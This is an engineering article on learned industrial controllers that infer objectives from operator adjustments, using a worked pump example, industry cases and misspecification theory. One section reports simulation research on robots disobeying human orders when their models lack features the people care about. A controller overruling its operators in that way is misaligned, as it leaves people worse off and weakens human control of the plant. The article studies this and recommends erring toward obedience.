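# Operator adjustments that a learned plant controller cannot explain: finding and adding the missing concern

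## What a controller can learn from an operator's adjustment

Automatic controllers run industrial plants and water systems under human supervision. A controller may hold a tank level or pipeline pressure steady for days, and an operator steps in when the result does not suit the plant. Engineers have begun to replace some hand-written control rules with rules that a machine-learning algorithm fits to data. Operators' adjustments can be part of that data, since each one carries some information, though incomplete, about how the people responsible want the plant to run. For example, an operator may slow a pump because a bearing is worn. If the controller's objective does not account for bearing wear, an algorithm that learns from the adjustment can only attribute the change to something else.

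### Loops, setpoints and clamps

A loop is a measured plant variable and the actuator (a valve, a pump motor, a heater) that keeps it where people want it. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, lists the parts as sensors, controller hardware, actuators and the communication of variables between them. The controller compares each measurement with the setpoint, the value the variable should have, and computes a new position for the actuator. When a disturbance such as a cold night shifts the measurement, the cycle repeats. Most loops use PID control, an old, dependable formula that computes the correction from the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. In a large plant the loops run inside a distributed control system (DCS), and a supervisory layer above them may choose the setpoints.

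The term operator adjustment covers changing a setpoint, switching a loop to manual and positioning the actuator by hand, and applying a limit clamp, which is a narrowed upper or lower bound on what the controller may do. Rockwell Automation's *Limits view parameters* describes control software in which the high clamp is the maximum value an output can take, 100 by default. If the controller requests more, the output stays at the limit and an alarm comes on. The software stores the limit without a reason for it.

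The Chemical Engineer's *Switching off* discusses why operators abandon advanced process control, which is software that coordinates many control loops and optimises across them. It warns that clamping variables within tight limits leaves the optimiser no room to manoeuvre, and that operators need training and discipline to resist doing so. But the first reason it lists for switching off is a missing constraint, one that the designers left out from the start or that became important later. So a clamp may be a bad habit, or it may be the operator's only way to enforce a constraint that nobody built in.

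### A learned controller that operators can stop

A learned controller has a decision rule or objective fitted to data. The common technique is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its rule to favour actions that bring a higher total reward.

One such controller has run a distillation tower in Japan for more than four years. ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker, uses the tower to purify butadiene at its Yokkaichi plant. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which reports a 2026 conference talk by the company's Yoshiro Sakura, describes how operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the tower level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS and its automation supplier, Yokogawa, trained the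 controller on a simulator they built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The controller then moved the valves itself for 35 days in early 2022 without an operator taking over. Over the following year, steam use was about 40% lower than under manual control.

Operators can stop the AI at any time and return the tower to ordinary DCS control. Fixed rules also limit the controller's outputs, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic trips that act when equipment reaches a dangerous state) remain active. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, ENEOS staff recall that during the 35 days several operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. A control record does not include such calls. If an operator had stopped the AI, the record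 would have shown the change of mode but not the concern behind it. Both accounts come from the supplier's side (Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage), so the reported savings deserve caution. The override is easier to accept because it is ordinary plant practice.

Yokogawa (2025) has since announced that several coordinated agents now control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, and it listed a significant decrease in manual intervention among the early results. Fewer interventions mean less work for operators, but they also provide fewer examples to learn from, so misreading any one of them matters more.

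The water-treatment start-up RLCore sells a reinforcement-learning product called RLTune that adjusts chemical dosing, pumping and aeration while the operator keeps manual control. Its chief executive, Ganesh Rao, illustrates why in WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* with the example of a football game. The operator knows that the game is on and that the load will rise, but the agent has no such information. Martha White, the company's chief technology officer, adds that RLTune does not learn directly from operators' interventions, only indirectly through the year or two of historical data it starts with. But if operators ran the pumps harder before kick-off in those years, the data include the extra pumping without the game that prompted it.

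### Features and inferred objectives

An optimising controller needs a numerical definition of good operation, called an objective. A feature is a quantity computed from plant data that the objective can reward or penalise, such as energy used per hour, degrees below a target temperature or the number of motor starts. Engineers usually combine features in a weighted sum. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, describe one for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. It adds the costs of electricity, gas and maintenance to penalties for temperature deviations, for switching units on and for running them too briefly. Wear and security of supply have no market price, so the builders had to weight those penalties relative to the monetary terms, using the factory's older rule-based controller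 as a reference.

An objective's feature space is the set of all features available to it. Changing the weights can make any of these features matter more or less, but a concern outside the feature space cannot have a weight. A missing concern is a concern outside the feature space that leads an operator to act.

Ordinary optimisation computes the best action from given weights. Inverse methods work backwards from the actions people took to find the weights under which those actions look most nearly optimal, and the result is called the inferred objective.

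Inverse optimisation treats each recorded decision as an answer to an optimisation problem whose constraints are known and whose weights are not. A common version chooses the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ [ w·f(xᵢ) − minₓ w·f(x) ]

Here xᵢ is the i-th decision on record, f(x) is the list of feature values a decision x produces, and w·f(x) is its weighted cost. The minimum is taken over every decision the constraints allowed at the time. Each bracket measures how far the weighted cost of the person's decision exceeds the lowest available, and it is zero when the weights explain the decision perfectly. The analyst has to fix the scale, for instance by setting one weight to 1, because weights of zero would make every decision look optimal.

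Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, applied a method of this type to historical production plans from a Dow chemical plant. They first interviewed a planner to list candidate cost terms, then fitted the weights. The dominant concerns were avoiding inventory shortages and keeping production cycles consistent in length, which planners interviewed afterwards found credible. However, the researchers had left some business-specific objectives off the list for confidentiality, so the fitted weights attribute the planners' behaviour only to the listed terms, even if the omitted objectives also influenced it.

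Inverse reinforcement learning does the same job for sequences of actions whose effects unfold over time. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out its maximum-entropy form for process control. This form allows for an expert who acts well but not perfectly, by making a sequence of states and actions exponentially more probable as its total reward rises:

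P(τ) ∝ P₀(τ) · exp( Σₜ r(xₜ, uₜ) )

Here τ is the whole sequence, xₜ is the plant's state at time t, uₜ is the action at that time and r is the reward. P₀(τ) accounts for how likely the plant's starting state was and how likely each later state was, given the actions. The algorithm adjusts r to make the recorded sequences as probable as possible. A cost is a negative reward, so setting r = −w·f(x, u) makes the cost the same weighted sum of features as before.

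Plants have two reasons to learn from operators' adjustments. First, control systems have accumulated very large records of past operation, and most controllers make little use of them. Second, written objectives are incomplete. Dixit and colleagues give several causes from production planning: wear has hidden costs that are hard to quantify, future demand is uncertain, nobody has settled how the competing goals rank, a decision at one site can affect the rest of the supply chain, and sometimes there is no documentation. An experienced planner has absorbed much of this, and the planner's decisions are the closest available record of it.

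A controller could also copy the operator's actions directly, without inferring an objective. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Reinforcement Learning for Process Control Using Transfer Learning*, prefer to recover the reward because it is closer to the intention behind an action and so helps a controller generalise to new conditions. But if the inferred reward is wrong, the controller carries the error over to equipment and dates for which nobody made the adjustment. There is still little industrial evidence for inverse methods. The Dow study worked offline from finished plans, and the 2025 process-control method has been tested only in simulation, on a stirred-tank reactor and a bioreactor.

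### A pump with one weight

A single pump is enough to show the arithmetic. Let u be its speed as a fraction of rated speed, so that u = 1 is full speed, and let the cost of running at that speed be

J(u) = w u² + (1 − u)²

The first term stands for energy and the second for the service that customers lose when the pump runs below full speed. The weight w sets how much energy matters relative to service. The cost is lowest where its slope, 2wu − 2(1 − u), is zero, which gives a best speed of

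u = 1/(1 + w)

With w = 1/9, the best speed is 0.90, where the total cost is 0.10, with 0.09 from energy and 0.01 from lost service. At full speed the total is 0.111, all of it from energy. At a speed of 0.80 the total is also 0.111, with 0.071 from energy and 0.040 from lost service.

The same equation can be solved for the weight. If an operator keeps choosing a speed u, the implied weight is w = 1/u − 1, so a steady choice of 0.90 recovers the weight 1/9. Every speed above zero and up to 1 implies some weight, even if the operator chose it for a reason unrelated to energy.

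The formula is a simplification that uses squares so that a reader can check every number by hand. In a pipe system where friction dominates, the power a pump draws rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Lost service depends on demand, which changes through the day, and a pump that must lift water to a height delivers nothing below some minimum speed.

### Wear, complaints and an inspection

Now suppose the operator caps the pump's top speed below 0.90. A worn bearing might be running hot, and the operator might want to protect it until it is replaced at the next shutdown. This reason applies only to that pump and only until the repair.

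The reason might instead be complaints from downstream. Fast flow stirs up sediment in old mains, and customers phone about brown water. Repairing the pump wouldn't solve this problem, and the operator would have the same reason to limit the flow from any other pump that feeds those mains.

An upcoming inspection is a different kind of reason for an adjustment, because it may affect every pump on the site and stops applying on a known date. For example, a regulator visits next week, and the supervisor wants the pressure well inside its permitted range until the visit is over.

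The control record could show the same upper bound on the same pump in all three cases. The cases differ in how long the adjustment should last and which other equipment it should cover, and a controller needs both pieces of information to apply the lesson beyond that pump.

### Three ways a concern can be missing

In the easiest case, the plant already records the concern but the objective doesn't use it. For example, a vibration sensor on the bearing may write to the plant's database every second while J(u) contains only energy and service. Such gaps can be deliberate. The builders of the Darmstadt controller left several available signals out of its inputs, including the thermal power of the heat producers, to imitate a typical factory with fewer sensors. If the omission was an oversight, someone has to notice the signal and add a term for it to the objective.

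Recorded data may also be enough to compute a concern, even though nobody has defined the computation. The manufacturer of Darmstadt's two combined heat and power units specifies a mean runtime of at least three hours, because frequent starts wear the machines out. The mean runtime is not recorded in the log, but it can be calculated from the times when each unit switched on and off. Until someone defines that calculation, the objective cannot penalise short mean runtimes. A more flexible model, such as a neural network, could in principle learn the calculation without a definition if it received a long enough stretch of the log and enough examples in which the mean runtime mattered.

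The hardest case is a concern that nobody records. The inspection date may exist only in the supervisor's diary, and the operator may not log complaint calls. Suppose every recorded value is the same on two Tuesdays, but the operator slows the pump on one because an inspection is near, and the pump runs at 0.90 on the other. A model that takes only recorded values as input has to return the same output for both days, however many parameters it has. If it is trained to minimise squared error, that output is the average of the two speeds, which is wrong for both days. Real days never agree exactly, which makes the problem worse, because a flexible model can then fit the past perfectly using an accidental difference, such as the outdoor temperature.

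Hidden variables do not solve this problem. The 2025 method by Lin and colleagues includes a latent context variable, a label that the algorithm infers from the records to separate operating modes. On the pump, such a label could separate slow days from ordinary ones once the operator had acted, but it could not provide the inspection date in advance or distinguish an inspection from a worn bearing if both led to the same clamp. For this kind of concern, more modelling of the same data will not help until someone records the reason or a measurement that tracks it. The category a concern belongs to can also vary between plants. Bearing wear, for example, is an unused signal at a plant with vibration sensors but an unrecorded one at a plant where the operator judges the bearing by ear.

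## How an inferred objective takes in the wrong reason

An operator caps pump A at 0.75 of its rated speed because its bearing is worn. The controller had been running the pump at 0.90, the best speed when the energy weight w is 1/9. The operator accepts that weight and would choose 0.90 if the bearing were sound. An algorithm that learns from the cap can explain it only in terms of energy and lost service, because those are the objective's only two features.

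### One worn bearing, two slow pumps

If the algorithm treats 0.75 as the operator's preferred speed, the implied weight is

w = 1/0.75 − 1 = 1/3

which is three times the true weight. The fit is perfect. With w = 1/3 the total cost is 0.25 at a speed of 0.75 and higher at every other speed (0.28 at 0.90, for example). The gap that inverse optimisation tries to minimise is therefore exactly zero, and no leftover error hints at another explanation.

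The wrong weight does no harm at first, because 0.75 is the right speed for pump A while its bearing is worn. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish using these methods to imitate a person from using them to find out what the person wants. For imitation, the inferred preferences can be wrong as long as they help to reproduce the behaviour, but for the second use they have to be right. A plant that applies an inferred weight to other pumps and later months has moved from the first use to the second, perhaps without anyone deciding to.

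Pump B is the same model as pump A and has the same objective, but its bearing is healthy. The controller now runs it at 0.75 too. Lost service rises from 0.01 to 0.0625 and energy cost falls from 0.09 to 0.0625, so the true total rises from 0.100 to 0.125, a quarter more than necessary. A performance report that used the inferred weight would show the total falling from 0.28 to 0.25, so engineers who monitor the controller by its own objective would think pump B had improved.

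Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) count such transfer as an advantage in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. For example, after a person pushes a robot arm closer to one table, the arm also moves closer to a second one. But on pump B, the reason transferred with the correction is wrong.

Some weeks later a maintenance crew replaces the bearing and the operator removes the cap. Pump A stays at 0.75, since that is the best speed under the inferred weight. Because removing the cap doesn't change the pump's behaviour, the algorithm gets no new correction to learn from. Somebody would have to raise the speed by hand often enough to bring the weight back down. The operators on pump B have even less information, because nobody ever capped that pump.

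### The standard correction update

The calculation so far assumes that the algorithm solves for the weight in one step. Many systems that learn from corrections adjust the weights a little after each one. For an objective made of costs, the usual rule is

new weights = old weights − α × (features after the correction − features before)

where α is a step size. If a correction reduces a feature, the rule concludes that the person dislikes that feature and raises its weight. Losey and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign, because their weights are rewards.

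The update was derived for robot arms that people push by hand. The derivation assumes that the corrected motion is better than the original under the person's true objective. It then looks for the weights that maximize the separation between the two motions minus a penalty, which is 1/(2α) times the squared distance from the starting weights. Setting the slope of that expression to zero gives the update. A smaller α therefore means that the engineers place more trust in their starting weights.

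For the pump, the features are u² and (1 − u)², the starting weights are 1/9 and 1, and α is 0.5.

| | Energy, u² | Lost service, (1 − u)² |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction (speed 0.90) | 0.8100 | 0.0100 |
| After the correction (speed 0.75) | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| Difference | −0.2475 | +0.0525 |
| Starting weight | 0.111 | 1.000 |
| New weight | 0.235 | 0.974 |

When both weights can move, the best speed is the service weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which here is 0.974/(0.235 + 0.974), or about 0.81. A single correction has moved the best speed more than half of the way from 0.90 to 0.75. At its new speed of 0.81, pump B has a cost of about 0.110 instead of 0.100.

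A further difficulty is that a clamp stays in force, whereas people stop pushing a robot arm once it does what they want. The clamp limits the pump in every control cycle in which the controller commands more than 0.75. If the algorithm counts each of those cycles as a correction, it counts one operator decision hundreds of times. The second correction takes the best speed to about 0.776, the third takes it to about 0.762, and later ones bring it closer to 0.75, where the weights have the same one-to-three ratio as in the one-step calculation. Reducing α to 0.05 makes the first correction much smaller, taking the speed only to 0.89, but the speed still converges to 0.75.

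### Updating one feature at a time

The standard update changes the weight of every feature that the correction happened to alter. In 2018 Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a more selective rule, which assumes that the user meant to change one feature, picks the most likely one and updates only its weight. They explain in their abstract, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), that real users' corrections do not isolate what the robot was doing wrong. Someone who pushes a robot's arm down towards a table, for example, may also tilt the cup it is holding.

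To choose a feature, Losey and colleagues' algorithm works out how changing each feature's weight would change the robot's planned motion, and compares the results with the observed correction. This is hard to compute in real time, so they assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The algorithm then only has to pick the feature that changed most during the correction. They normalise the features so that the changes are on a common scale.

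The selective rule, which updates one feature at a time, helps when the right feature is on the list. In a simulation where the user kept accidentally pulling the arm towards their own body, the user had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps under the standard update and 3.56 under the selective rule. A study with twelve people gave more mixed results. When two weights started out wrong, participants taught the robot more accurately with the selective rule. When only the height above the table was wrong, the selective rule protected the cup's angle better but learned the height less well. It produced fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, but made no significant difference to how long or how hard people pushed.

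On pump A, energy changed by 0.2475 and lost service by 0.0525, so the rule picks energy. It raises the energy weight to 0.235 and leaves the service weight at 1, which again puts the best speed at about 0.81. The pump runs almost exactly as it did under the standard update, but the algorithm now attributes the whole correction to energy. The more exact version of the rule also picks energy, because the best speed is nine times as sensitive to the energy weight as to the service weight.

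Scaling can also determine which feature's weight the rule changes. Suppose the engineers had recorded lost service in units that made its numbers five times larger, and made its weight five times smaller to compensate. The objective would be the same, but lost service would now change by 0.2625, more than energy does, so the rule would lower the service weight instead. Neither weight change is related to the bearing. Losey and colleagues assume throughout that the robot knows the relevant features. The rule was designed to sort out accidental changes among those features, so it does not help when the operator's reason is not one of them.

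### Why a good fit gives no warning

Statisticians know a close relative of this problem as omitted-variable bias. Suppose that the true relationship is

y = a + b x + c z + noise

and that an analyst who has no record of z fits y to x alone. If the noise is unrelated to x, then with enough data the estimated slope settles at

b + c × cov(x, z)/var(x)

The second term is the bias. It is zero if z has no effect (c = 0) or if z is uncorrelated with x. Otherwise, the estimate for x includes part of z's effect.

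In an invented example from a pumping station, let y be how far an operator slows the pump below 0.90, let x be 1 on days with a high electricity tariff and 0 on other days, and let z be 1 when the bearing runs hot. The operator ignores the tariff and slows the pump by 0.15 whenever the bearing is hot. High tariffs and hot bearings both tend to occur in summer, so the bearing is hot on 80% of high-tariff days and 20% of other days. The fitted effect of the tariff is then 0.15 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.09. An engineer reading that number would reach the plausible but false conclusion that the operator slows the pump to save electricity when it is expensive.

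If the bearing is hot on every high-tariff day and on no other day, the fitted effect is the full 0.15 and the model predicts every slowdown correctly. The more closely the missing concern follows the known feature, the better the wrong model fits. Testing on held-out data does not reveal the mistake if the held-out days come from the same summer, because tariff and temperature move together on those days too. Collecting more such days makes the analyst more confident in the wrong estimate, because the margin of error around 0.09 shrinks while the estimate stays no closer to zero.

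A steady, unrecorded reason for running slowly can distort an inferred objective but not the slope of an ordinary regression. If the bearing had been equally worn on every day of the record, the regression's constant term a would have absorbed the effect and left the tariff's slope unchanged. Adding a constant to a weighted sum of energy and service does not change which speed is best, so the fit can account for the wear only by changing the weights.

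The mistake shows up when the two explanations call for different pump speeds, for example when a crew replaces the bearing in July while tariffs are still high. But by then the controller may be slowing the pump by itself on high-tariff days. The data will contradict the wrong explanation only if an operator notices and speeds the pump up, and a pump that runs somewhat slowly is easy to leave alone. Corrections given to robots can be ambiguous in the same way. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), no model could tell from the corrections which of two neighbouring objects mattered.

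### Three errors with different remedies

When engineers find that a controller has learned the wrong thing from an adjustment, they need to know which error it made, because different errors need different repairs.

In the pump example, the algorithm attributes the operator's adjustment to a feature that is merely correlated with the real reason. The error spreads to all equipment that shares that feature's weight, and more adjustments of the same kind reinforce it. The remedy is to add the missing feature or to collect data in which the real reason and the credited feature vary separately.

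An algorithm can also credit the right feature and still treat a temporary limit as a lasting preference. Suppose an inspection is coming up and the objective already penalises pressure near the edge of its permitted range. The weight on that penalty should be higher only until the inspector leaves, but the standard update cannot distinguish a temporary change from a permanent one. Losey and colleagues treat the person's objective as constant during the task. Their estimate is the starting weights plus α times the sum of all past corrections, so an old correction counts as much as a new one. Engineers could let old corrections fade, but the operators' permanent preferences would then fade at the same rate. The algorithm needs an end date for the limit or a condition under which it applies.

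The opposite mistake is to dismiss a purposeful act as noise. In the maximum-entropy form, applied to a single choice of speed, the probability of u is proportional to exp(−k J(u)), where a larger k means a more precise operator. With the true energy weight, J is 0.025 higher at a speed of 0.75 than at the best speed, 0.90. If engineers set k to 10, 0.75 is about 78% as likely as 0.90, and the cap looks like ordinary imprecision. If they set k to 200, the same choice is less than 1% as likely, which is strong evidence for changing the weight. A controller that treats the cap as noise leaves pump B alone, but it will return pump A to 0.90 as soon as the clamp lapses, even though the bearing is still worn.

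An algorithm restricted to known features can attribute an unexplained adjustment only to the weights or to noise. Changing k shifts the attribution from one to the other, but both are wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, argue that even methods that track their uncertainty have this limitation, because they compare the available hypotheses with each other without checking whether all of them are wrong. They also concede that a missing concern can pass for slight noise when the known features explain an action fairly well. A cap at 0.88 would be such a case, because it raises the pump's cost by only 0.0004, which is too little to call for an explanation even at k = 200.

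Learning both what operators want and how often they slip requires some information from outside the record of their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann studied this problem in 2018. According to Skalse and Abate's summary of that work, if the algorithm prefers the simplest joint account of a person's goals and errors, there are always degenerate solutions that fit the behaviour but get the goals wrong.

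### What the theorems prove

Steinhardt and Evans wrote about the danger in a February 2017 post, *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning*, which Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) cite in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. Skalse and Abate give the most complete mathematical results. They study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the learner assumes the wrong rule for how people turn preferences into behaviour. They assume finitely many states and actions, and a learner that sees unlimited data.

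Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first count an inference as successful if the inferred reward has exactly the same best courses of action as the true one. By this standard, a learner that assumes people act optimally tolerates no departure from that assumption. A learner that assumes people act noisily, in the exponential form above, succeeds as long as the action they take most often in each situation is the best one, however irregular they are otherwise and even if its value of k is wrong.

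If energy and service are the pump's true objective, the worn bearing counts as a disturbance of the operator's behaviour. If the operator holds the pump at 0.75 on most days, the most common action is not the best one for energy and service, so that condition is not met and the guarantee fails. If the cap is in force on one day in twenty, the most common action is still 0.90 and the guarantee holds, provided the algorithm learns from all the days. An algorithm that learns only from corrections discards the nineteen days on which the operator was content with 0.90, which would have kept the energy weight near 1/9.

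The same paper proves that, under any of the standard assumptions, inference is not robust to a wrong model of the plant or a wrong discount rate (the rate at which future rewards lose value). Either error can occur with a worn bearing. The operator may care only about service and slow the pump because a breakdown would interrupt it for days, while the controller's simulator contains no breakdowns. In that case the controller is missing a consequence rather than a value. An operator who is thinking of next month's shutdown may also give the future more weight than a controller tuned to save energy today.

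Even if exact agreement is not required, small errors in the assumptions can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure this error as a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all courses of action identically, to 1. If the assumed discount rate or plant model is wrong by any amount, the learner cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, a distance at which two rewards have almost nothing in common. If the learner may consider every reward of a given size and the rule linking preferences to behaviour is continuous, an arbitrarily small disturbance of the observed behaviour removes any guarantee of an error below 1.

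These worst-case results show that no guarantee exists, but not how often a plant would meet the bad cases. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong assumptions about human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the assumptions improved. The pump is also much less sensitive than the worst case. Near 0.90, a 1% change in the operator's speed changes the implied energy weight by about 10%, so the weight is sensitive to the speed but changes in proportion to it.

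Some of the negative theorems may not apply to a plant objective with a handful of weights, because their proofs rely on pairs of rewards that a short list of features could exclude. Skalse and Abate raise this possibility, with the proviso that the true reward must remain among those the learner can consider, as their framework assumes. That assumption fails when an operator acts on a concern that has no feature, which is more likely with a shorter list.

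## Obeying the adjustment, recording the reason and delaying the learning

When the operator caps pump A at 0.75, the controller has to apply the cap immediately, within the plant's existing interlocks, but interpreting the cap can wait. The software records the change as a held adjustment, which means the learning algorithm does not update the inferred objective until someone has explained why the operator acted.

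The hold on learning has to cover the data recorded under the cap as well as the cap itself. That data shows pump A running at 0.75, and an algorithm that trains on it later could learn the wrong energy weight without ever processing a correction. If the record marks when the cap started and ended, engineers can leave out the data from that period when they fit the objective. They can still use it to fit the plant model, because the flow a pump delivers at 0.75 does not depend on why it runs at that speed.

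Waiting can also be a mistake. Suppose the operator really did want to save energy, with a weight of 1/3. While the algorithm waits, pump B stays at 0.90 and its cost is 0.28 instead of 0.25, a loss of 0.03. If the reason was the bearing and the algorithm learns the higher energy weight anyway, the loss is 0.025. The hourly losses are about equal, but the wait ends when someone explains the adjustment, while a wrong weight can persist unnoticed for months. Learning less from adjustments that the known features explain badly would not prevent the wrong weight here, because a higher energy weight explains this cap perfectly.

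### Obedience when a feature is missing

A controller that infers what people want could go further and overrule an order that looks like a mistake. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied when this pays. In their model, a person gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot either follows it or does something else. The person knows the feature weights but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot estimates the weights from the orders so far and takes the action that its estimate rates highest. The researchers measured the robot's autonomy advantage,

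Δ = E[ R(robot's action) − R(person's order) ]

where R is the true reward and E is the average over many trials. Δ is zero for a robot that always obeys, so any gain has to come from disobedience.

If the robot's model is right and the person sometimes errs, a robot that acts on the average of the plausible weights does better than one that always obeys. But in simulations with ten possible actions at each step, a robot that lacked some of the features the person cares about could leave the person worse off than one that simply followed orders. It also disobeyed more often than it would have with the correct model. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model, and still did better than one that always obeyed.

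Part of the explanation is that some orders are not the best choice under any weights on the known features, so a robot that optimises those features will never carry them out. More simply, a controller on pump A could disobey because months at 0.90 had made it confident enough of its energy weight to treat the cap as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless of its own estimates. For each order, it fits weights to that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to the same action. If the check fails too often, the robot probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when none were. The check would pass on pump A, though, because a higher energy weight would explain the cap.

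These results come from simulations in which each step is independent of the last and the person's preferences never change, so they are weak evidence of how often a plant controller would be right to disobey. They still support the researchers' advice to err on the side of obedience while the model of what people want is incomplete. In the researchers' model, however, an order is always both a command and evidence of what the person wants, whereas a plant that holds an adjustment can obey it without yet learning from it.

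### What to record

The software that enforces a clamp may store only the limit, so the plant has to collect the rest of the record when the operator makes the change. An invented record for pump A might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Pump A, upper speed limit | Keeps the lesson away from pump B until someone knows that the reason applies there |
| Old and new value | 1.00 and 0.75 | Lets an operator restore the old limit and an engineer calculate what the new one costs |
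| Plant state | Flow, pressure, tariff, bearing temperature | Allows comparison with similar hours without a cap, and a search for signals that track the reason |
| Controller's request | Speed of 0.90 | Shows whether the cap changes anything |
| Stated reason | "Bearing hot and noisy" | Suggests which feature is missing |
| Expected end | Shutdown in 14 days | Separates a temporary limit from a lasting preference and sets a date for review |
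| Person and shift | Operator's name, night shift | Tells engineers whom to ask, and whether other shifts do the same |

The controller's request is the easiest field to lose. Once the cap is in force, the pump runs at 0.75 whether the controller requests 0.76 or 0.90, so the software has to log the request before applying the limit. It should also store the cap as one event with a start and an end, so that a learning algorithm counts it only once.

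The operator has to supply only the reason and the end date, and may not know either. In that case, "unknown" is more useful than a guess, because a guessed reason could end the hold on learning from the adjustment. If managers use the recorded names to count each operator's interventions, operators will have a motive to give whichever reason attracts the fewest questions.

### Sorting the causes

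Most reasons for overriding a controller have nothing to do with a missing concern. In his article in The Chemical Engineer on switching controllers off, the consultant Howard Boder lists about ten causes besides a missing constraint. The controller's model of the plant may have been wrong from the start, or may have become inaccurate since, for instance because the unit now runs at a different feed rate. Engineers may have tuned the controller badly or set up the optimiser to push towards the wrong limits. Other causes come from how the plant introduced the software. An operator who was on leave during the training and first uses the controller on a night shift has a legitimate reason to turn it off. Some operators also prefer to run the unit themselves.

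An operator may also object to a correct move. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a paper machine in which two steam pressures control the paper's moisture at two points. When one pressure reaches its limit, the controller lets the first moisture drift off target to bring the second closer to its own. This looks like an overreaction to an operator used to separate loops. The paper suggests displaying the controller's predictions and highlighting the active limits so that operators can see the trade-off.

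The records can separate many of these causes if engineers check them in a sensible order:

1. Compare the controller's predictions with the measurements from the hours before the adjustment. A large gap in the size or timing of a response points to the model or to a faulty sensor.
2. If the predictions were good, look at the controller's moves. Abrupt or oscillating moves suggest poor tuning.
3. Check whether another variable had reached a limit. If it had, the controller may have made a sound trade-off that the operator did not recognise.
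4. Compare people and shifts. Overrides that come from one shift suggest a gap in training, and overrides by one person across unrelated equipment suggest a preference for manual control.
5. Treat what remains as a possible missing concern, especially if several operators make the same change to the same equipment under similar conditions.

The fourth check can mislead, because the one operator who slows pump A may be the only one who can hear that its bearing is failing. An engineer should talk to that person before attributing the cap to habit.

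Changed business conditions can produce the same records as a missing concern. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) describes a plant that used to sell everything it could make but now runs at lower rates, where keeping costs down matters more than throughput. If operators limit a controller that still maximises throughput, it may already have all the features it needs but with outdated weights. The adjustments are then good evidence for changing the weights, and engineers can release them for learning.

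Boder doesn't say how often each cause occurs, so we can't use his list to estimate what share of clamps reflect a missing concern. The list is still a strong argument for delaying learning from adjustments, because an algorithm that learned from all of them would mistake the effects of bad tuning and missed training for preferences about how to run the plant.

### When clamps accumulate

The main objection to obeying every adjustment is that clamps build up. A refinery once asked Boder to examine an optimiser that coordinated several controllers on a fluid catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The optimiser had been off for quite a while. Boder found that operators had gradually clamped most of the upper and lower limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, and many of the limits on product quality and safety, which left the optimiser no freedom. He says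 this is the most common problem he has seen with such controllers, and he has also met it in petrochemical plants.

Each clamp may have been sensible when an operator set it, but each also takes one flow out of the optimiser's control. An optimiser that can move ten flows has nothing left to decide once all ten are clamped, and this can happen without any operator intending it.

Expiry dates and regular review address this objection without weakening the operator's authority. When an operator sets a clamp, the software prompts for an end date and supplies a short default if the operator has none. On that date, it prompts for confirmation that the reason still applies. If nobody answers, a protective clamp should stay in force while the question goes to a supervisor, because letting it lapse would return pump A to 0.90 even if the bearing was still worn. The hold on learning should also continue,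 because the lack of an answer does not explain the adjustment.

Operators should have to give a reason when they renew a clamp. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an alert that recommended blood-pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease. Doctors had to give a reason to override the alert, but could postpone it to the next visit without one. They postponed it in 182 of 1,243 cases, and in 18 of those they postponed it again, sometimes over several visits. The researchers note that busy doctors may have had good grounds to wait, but may also have postponed to avoid giving a reason. An operator who can renew a clamp with one click could avoid giving a reason in the same way.

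Operations staff could review the open clamps during checks they already make. Forbes and colleagues suggest that operations staff monitor advanced controllers daily to weekly, and that engineers examine the underlying technology monthly to quarterly.

A plant can also stop clamps from building up by locking some of the limits. Boder says most plants let operators change limits and take non-critical variables out of the controller, while a few lock some limits so that operators can change only the essential ones or switch the controller off. If an operator switches it off, the engineers have to deal with the problem. But Boder thinks locking gives good operators less scope to think creatively about the limits they watch.

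Locking also destroys information that a controller could learn from. A cap of 0.75 on pump A identifies the equipment and the speed that worries the operator, but a switch to manual may show only that something was wrong somewhere in the unit. Where safety allows, open limits with expiry dates therefore suit a learning controller better than locked ones.

### Pricing a clamp

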